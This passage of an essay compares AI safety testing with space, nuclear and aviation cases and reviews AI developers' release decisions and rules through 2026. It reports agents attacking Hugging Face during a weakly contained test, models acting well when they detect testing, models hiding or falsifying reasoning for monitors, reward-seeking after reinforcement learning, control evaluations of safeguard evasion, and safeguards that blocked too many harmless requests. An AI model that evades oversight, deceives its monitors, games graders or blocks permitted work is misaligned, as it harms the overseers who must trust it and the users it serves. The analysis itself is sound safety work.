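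Precautions against other faults may also have contributed to the loss of Mars Observer. The physics organisation AIP says NASA had first planned to pressurise the tanks soon after launch. Waiting protected them against a leaky regulator during the journey, but it gave the oxidiser 11 months to seep through the valves. According to JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*, switching off the transmitter protected it from shock but made the cause of the failure much harder to find.

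AI developers can make the same mistake by reusing a test that worked on earlier models, such as one with a token limit too low for newer models. The NASA board could use known chemistry to estimate how much oxidiser would burst a tube, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of how much extra training would make a model dangerous.

The Moon landing of July 1969 succeeded on the first attempt, after NASA had rehearsed most of it in flights where less could go wrong. Robotic probes had already shown that the surface would support a spacecraft. Apollo 7 tested the main crew capsule in Earth orbit in October 1968, and Apollo 8 took astronauts around the Moon that December. Apollo 9 tested the landing craft in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 flew it to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. The only new steps for Apollo 11 were the final descent, the landing and the take-off.

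The success of the first Moon landing also depended on several years of correcting earlier failures. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal that NASA had not classed as hazardous. NASA then redesigned the hatch and removed many flammable materials. In April 1968 the Moon rocket shook violently and lost two engines on an uncrewed flight. Engineers dealt with the shaking and the engine failures before the rocket carried people.

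Apollo is the most encouraging of the space cases for AI, because it shows that people can prepare for a critical try by breaking it into smaller steps. But NASA decided what each flight would add. AI developers have less control, since one training run can improve many abilities at once, including some nobody intended. Lunar gravity was also the same for Apollo 10 as for Apollo 11, whereas a model with a real chance to do harm may behave differently than it did in testing.

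### Nuclear weapons

Before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists had to rule out a disaster they could not safely test for. In 1942, some of them had worried that an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, interviewed in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, recalled calculating whether two nitrogen nuclei could react this way and finding it "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later made a more careful calculation at Los Alamos.

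Fusion can spread through the air only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. When Los Alamos physicists wrote up this argument in 1946, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, for instance about how readily nitrogen nuclei would react. The energy losses still exceeded the energy produced by a factor of at least about 1.6, even at temperatures far above what the bombs of the time could produce in a large volume of air.

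The physicists acknowledged that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, and recommended further work. Their result could be no more certain than that argument, a problem that *Probing the Improbable* describes. Other physicists returned to the question in 1979 and concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction.

A later calculation underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), planners expected 6 megatons and got 15. The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the predicted range at 4 to 8 megatons, so the yield was almost twice the highest estimate. Fallout contaminated the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

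Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the error to the lithium fuel, which added far more to the explosion than the bomb's designers had expected. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which they knew would react. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute very little, but fast neutrons from the explosion split it and produced more fusion fuel.

Expert physicists made both predictions. To predict Bravo's yield, the designers had to include every important reaction at roughly the right strength, and they left one out. The argument that Trinity would not ignite the atmosphere only had to show that energy losses would exceed gains, so it could be right even if individual quantities were far off. It could still have failed if the physicists had overlooked some other way for the air to burn. Trinity's safe outcome is weak evidence that such arguments are reliable, because nobody would have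 survived to record a fatal mistake.

A safety argument of this kind would be very useful for AI, but developers have no equivalent of the energy balance, because no known law limits what a model of a given size and training can do. They can still follow the physicists in assuming the worst where they are uncertain, as Anthropic did about known biological weapons.

Castle Bravo also shows that a test can itself cause harm. Its planners based their precautions on the yield they expected, so the precautions were inadequate because they had underestimated the yield. Similarly, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test whose containment was too weak for what they could do.

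### Aircraft

Before a new type of aircraft can carry airline passengers, it has to pass certification tests, many of which exist because of earlier crashes. The manufacturer uses analysis, ground tests and test flights to show a regulator that the aircraft meets detailed safety standards. After a serious accident, investigators study what happened, and regulators use the findings to change those standards and order repairs to aircraft already in service. Evaluators who test AI for catastrophic abilities have no comparable record of catastrophes to draw on.

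Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification in 2017 with a dangerous flaw. A system called MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be pitched too steeply, but it relied on only one sensor at a time. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a false activation. It had also made MCAS more powerful during development without fully reassessing the risk, and left it out of the pilots' manual.

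On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight data recorder within days, and on 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued emergency instructions for pilots. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem.

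The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, before the software was ready, MCAS contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for 20 months.

After the first crash, the authorities had good evidence of the cause and the power to ground the fleet, but they acted too slowly. They may also have underestimated the urgency. Fifteen crashes over several decades would mean roughly one every two or three years for a full-sized fleet, but the second crash came within five months, when only a few hundred of the aircraft were in service. OpenAI's response to the June 2026 alert about its hacking tests was a similar mistake.

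Aviation's approach of learning from accidents depends on stable conditions. Aircraft of the same type are nearly identical and stay in service for decades, and the physics of flight is well understood. A crash can kill hundreds of people, but investigators can still study it and regulators can still protect everyone else. AI models change too quickly for people to build up experience this slowly, and their worst failures might not be contained.

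In some ways AI developers are better placed than makers of other technologies to investigate and correct failures after release. A company that hosts a model can record every word it produces and withdraw it everywhere within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Independent investigation is weaker than in other industries, because outside evaluators depend on the access companies choose to give.

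### What copying a model can and cannot fix

Unlike a spacecraft, an AI model can be copied, paused and rerun, which is a strong objection to the comparison. If Mars Observer had been software, investigators could have replayed its last minutes until they found the fault. An AI developer can run millions of tests on exact copies of a model, examine earlier versions from its training, and try a correction on one copy without risking the others. Comparing AI with the two probes therefore makes it look harder to correct than it is, at least while the developer still controls every copy.

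But a developer can copy only the model, not the world it acts on. After an attack, the developer can restore an earlier version of the model but can't make stolen information secret again. Copying can also spread a fault, because thousands of copies of a model may make the same mistake when given the same input, whereas sensors can fail differently on two aircraft of the same type. And unlike a leaking valve, a model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested, so a million reruns could all be misleading in the same way.

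The space failures also reflect how much risk NASA was willing to accept. The board that investigated the loss of Mars Observer criticised NASA for removing backup parts from the propulsion system to save a few pounds of weight. More money or time might have prevented the loss. AI developers would have good reason to spend much more if a failure could be catastrophic, although competition gives them a reason to spend less.

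The cases are also a biased sample. Writers remember Mars Observer and Castle Bravo because they went wrong, and the Moon landing because it went right, so these cases can't show how often careful preparation succeeds. The study of 222 drugs is better evidence because it includes every new drug approved over ten years. But it measures how often testing misses survivable harms that doctors and regulators can notice and usually manage with a warning, and testing matters least for harms of this kind.

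## How release decisions have used test results

AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, whereas regulators make that decision for drugs and airliners. Developers compare test results with thresholds that they have set and can change. Their published decisions since 2025 show how they respond to reassuring, alarming and unclear results. The precautions they take may improve the test, make a failure easier to survive or help people correct it sooner, but few do all three.

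### Safety margins and the "cannot rule out" rule

Tests can understate a model's abilities, and the next model may be much better, so developers try to act before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, required tests at least every time effective training computation (which also counts improvements in training methods) grew fourfold. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective computation at which it expected danger. If a model was just below the warning level, effective computation could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a margin of only about a factor of 1.5 for anything the tests had missed. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth a factor of more than five, so a single technique that the evaluators hadn't tried could exceed that margin.

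A later version of the policy instead required stronger protections when test results were unclear. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must apply them if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. If unclear results did not require these protections, a developer could avoid them by testing badly.

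Arithmetic supports treating the two alike. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would cause a loss *L*, and that safeguards cost *C* and prevent a fraction *e* of the loss. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds *C*/(*eL*). If the loss is 1,000 times the cost and the safeguards prevent half of it, this threshold is 0.2%. Tests can rarely show that the chance of danger is that low. In the earlier example with a 10% chance that the whole safety argument was wrong, even perfect results left a 2% chance of danger.

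The rule makes failures less harmful, but it doesn't improve the tests. It may even weaken the incentive to improve them, because a developer that has already applied the protections gains less from a definite test result.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. That February, it had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but warned that its next models might. It began preparing the protections then, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

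The results for Opus 4 were unclear. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 42% for those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 25% for those with only the internet. Opus 4 clearly helped with planning, but the trial did not show whether anyone could carry out the plans, a question Hong and colleagues later tested in a laboratory. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having determined that it needed them, and released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary standard, ASL-2.

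The protections against misuse cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Automatic classifiers check users' requests and the model's replies, and block those that would help with such weapons. They are meant to stop long, step-by-step assistance, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways to get around the safeguards. When it learns of one, it generates many similar attacks and trains a new classifier on them.

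ASL-3 also includes over 100 measures to protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and a thief could copy only ten megabytes a second, the theft would take about 28 hours, which would give staff time to notice. Anthropic designed the standard to resist sophisticated criminals and terrorists, so it gives less assurance against theft by a state.

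Anthropic could reverse its decision to apply the protections to Opus 4 with little harm. It said that it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. The mistake would then have cost some money and annoyed some users with legitimate questions. Starting early also let Anthropic practise using the protections and correct them while less was at stake, on a model that might not have needed them. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, applying protections although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

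### From inability to safeguards

Before 2025, developers had mostly relied on inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly test scores undermined these arguments. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts who could use the internet. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in early 2025 that inability arguments would fail within a year.

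Shlegeris was roughly right about known weapons in the hands of beginners. Opus 4 came out within months, and several other companies also added safeguards that year because they could not rule out the danger. But in November 2026 Anthropic still argued that its models could not yet replace a specialist in novel weapons.

Once a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer has to show that its safeguards would prevent the harm. Testers can check whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether skilled attackers can make it comply. They can also run control evaluations for harm that the model might do on its own initiative. These evaluations assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards. People devise strategies for the model to use, and the evaluators check whether any of them get past the safeguards. Shlegeris compares this to a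 bank that takes precautions against dishonest staff without knowing which staff are dishonest.

These tests also have weaknesses. If 300 independent attempts to break a safeguard fail, the success rate of similar attempts is below 1% by the 3/*n* bound, but real attackers learn from one another and can keep trying. In early 2025 Lawrence Chan, then at METR, thought the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that containment could still fail badly.

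A large advantage of arguments from safeguards is that developers can often find the flaws in them before anyone is hurt. When a paid tester reports a jailbreak, the developer can fix it the same week. A flaw in an inability argument may go unnoticed until someone uses the model to do harm. Moving from inability arguments to arguments from safeguards therefore speeds up correction, if the developer hosts the model and can update its safeguards.

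### Mythos Preview and restricted release

Anthropic had a much more alarming result in April 2026. According to Reis in *The Mythos Threshold*, its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave a group of organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had models this capable. The first organisations included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. *Inside Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an independent analysis of the system card, puts the number of partners at over 50.

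Each repair makes later failures less harmful, whoever causes them. A vulnerability that Microsoft has fixed is no use to an attacker with a stolen copy of Mythos or with another company's model. The restriction also made failures easier to correct, because Anthropic knew who was using the model and could cut off any of them, although a partner that lost access would still know about the vulnerabilities the model had already found.

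But a few dozen security teams are a poor sample of the public. They could show Anthropic how useful the model was for defence, yet had little reason to try the tricks criminals would use to get round safeguards. Restricting access also does little to prevent failures that come from the model's own behaviour, since trusted users can set those off too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that policymakers should focus less exclusively on malicious users and more on how a capable model behaves when it has a hard goal and imperfectly enforced limits.

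Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The model, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, and it was changed soon after release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public | It had built new safeguards |
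| 12 June | Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A US government export-control directive |
| June | Anthropic made hidden limits on AI research requests visible to users | An outcry from researchers |
| August | Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% | It was blocking too many harmless ones |

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records the suspension, which shows how fast a company can withdraw a model it hosts. The programmer Osmani links to reports that security research at Amazon led to the suspension and that the US later lifted the controls. If the reports are right, outsiders found something within days of the release that worried the government more than Anthropic's own test results had worried the company.

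The hidden limits were a different kind of mistake. Anthropic had mentioned them in the system card, but users could not see when they applied. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement to Wired that Willison quotes. No capability test would have found this problem, which was a policy that people objected to once they knew about it.

The August change is harder to judge. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests that Fable 5 had blocked were dangerous. Removing 850 of the blocks could keep all 10 dangerous requests blocked or let all 10 through, and complaints from legitimate users would fall by almost the same amount in either case. Users complain about being wrongly blocked but not about getting dangerous help,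 so a developer that adjusts its safeguards according to feedback will tend to make them too loose unless it also tests them with simulated attacks.

Monitoring after release also provides some evidence. In September Anthropic said it had blocked misuse of its models that could have supported biological weapons, and that its latest models had stronger safeguards on such research (Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, 2026). These cases, like the hacking campaign Anthropic stopped in 2025, don't show how many others it missed.

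### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

By November 2026 Anthropic routinely offered two levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. Anthropic can therefore release a capability to some users without releasing it to everyone. If it misjudges a Mythos user, the mistake is also easier to trace, because Anthropic has checked who the user is.

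It still had to decide whether the model had reached CB-2, the threshold for helping a well-resourced team develop a novel weapon. Teams of specialists spent 16 hours using Mythos 5.2 on one of two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card:

- Of the 16 people in each scenario, 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished in the time without the model.
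- Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
- No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. The first two results show that the model saves experts a great deal of time, since 16 hours is only two working days. But the threshold concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, and a model whose ideas are bad is a poor replacement even if it produces them quickly. The low feasibility scores are therefore the strongest evidence for Anthropic's conclusion.

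Those scores may be too low, because the teams also had serious problems with the software they used to access the model, and Anthropic did not necessarily blame the model for these problems. Better software might raise the scores without any change to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had also expressed "some uncertainty" about the same judgement two months earlier.

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's trigger was unstated. Anthropic could easily address this by publishing the figure before the specialists start work, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts. Outsiders could then check whether the company followed its own rule.

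The other disputed decision concerned AI research. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 days after METR's estimate that its progress had roughly doubled in speed, but did not consider its AI research threshold crossed. Mowshowitz wrote that readers were being "gaslit".

In Anthropic's defence, the evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. But under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, this uncertainty would have been a reason to treat the threshold as crossed. A developer that assumes one threshold is crossed when the evidence is unclear, but assumes another is not, is using its own judgement in both cases, whatever its policy says.

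### Movable thresholds and commercial pressure

Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists new versions of the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Some revision is sensible, since early definitions were vague and developers have learned more about the threats. But a threshold is much less useful if a company can rewrite it just as its models approach it. When Opus 4 came out, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that no binding US rule required developers to follow their safety plans.

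A passing result also means less if a developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes. Suppose a test catches a fault 80% of the time, and every new version of the model still has the fault. Each version then has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer tries five versions and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Developers can reduce this problem by holding back some tests and using them only once, after training is finished.

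Competition tempts developers to read ambiguous results favourably. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that some models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

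The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the article can't show how common these views are. But the sources have seen models that outsiders have not, and before the GPT-4o update, a few testers' unease was a better guide than good scores.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

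Some employees favour keeping the most capable models inside their companies and selling only the results of the models' work. This would prevent most misuse by outsiders, but it would also remove the users who find faults that tests miss. The risks from internal use would remain. METR warned about these risks in January 2025, and the attack on Hugging Face demonstrated them. Companies would need much stronger monitoring to make up for the lost feedback.

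### Laws on reporting incidents

When a model fails, other developers can correct the same fault only if they hear about it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible fixes to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to fine developers from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

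California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This partly addresses the complaint that such frameworks are voluntary, although each developer still sets its own thresholds.

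California defines critical incidents narrowly. They include loss of control of a model or theft of its weights that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed anyway, may not have qualified, because it injured nobody and OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive staff. The law may therefore not cover the smaller failures from which developers could learn with the least harm.

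Reporting laws speed up correction but don't prevent the first failure. They could also improve tests, because evaluators could compare incidents with what testing had predicted. Reporting depends on developers noticing incidents and recognising them as reportable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to reduce this reliance on developers. The company plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and report incidents themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to include evaluators with access like that of employees, mandatory audits and a speed limit on AI-driven AI research, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

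### Proposals to slow down together

In late 2026 the companies also began to discuss limiting how capable their models become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Because the limits would change over time, the education technologist Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there were no limits.

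OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers stop at an agreed level of progress until their ability to monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by pretraining loss, or by perplexity, which expresses the same thing on a different scale. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position.

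A shared limit would give developers more time to respond to warnings. In the earlier example, a precursor gave 14 months' warning and safeguards took 18 months to build. Cutting the rate of progress by a quarter would stretch the warning to almost 19 months, just enough to finish the safeguards if developers noticed the precursor right away. Evaluators would also have longer to run their tests, but the tests would otherwise be no better.

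Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone was not enough. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so models with the same loss can differ widely in capability, as GPT-4o and o3 did. If developers agreed to limit only loss, they would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. In the training runs described earlier, reinforcement learning made models more aware of tests and more inclined to do whatever they expected a grader to reward.

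Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the companies' figures are not comparable and outsiders can't check them. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposals named nobody to verify compliance. A company that suspected its rivals of cheating would have little reason to keep to the limit. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators in the companies to check the measurements and whether a developer that claimed to have stopped had done so.
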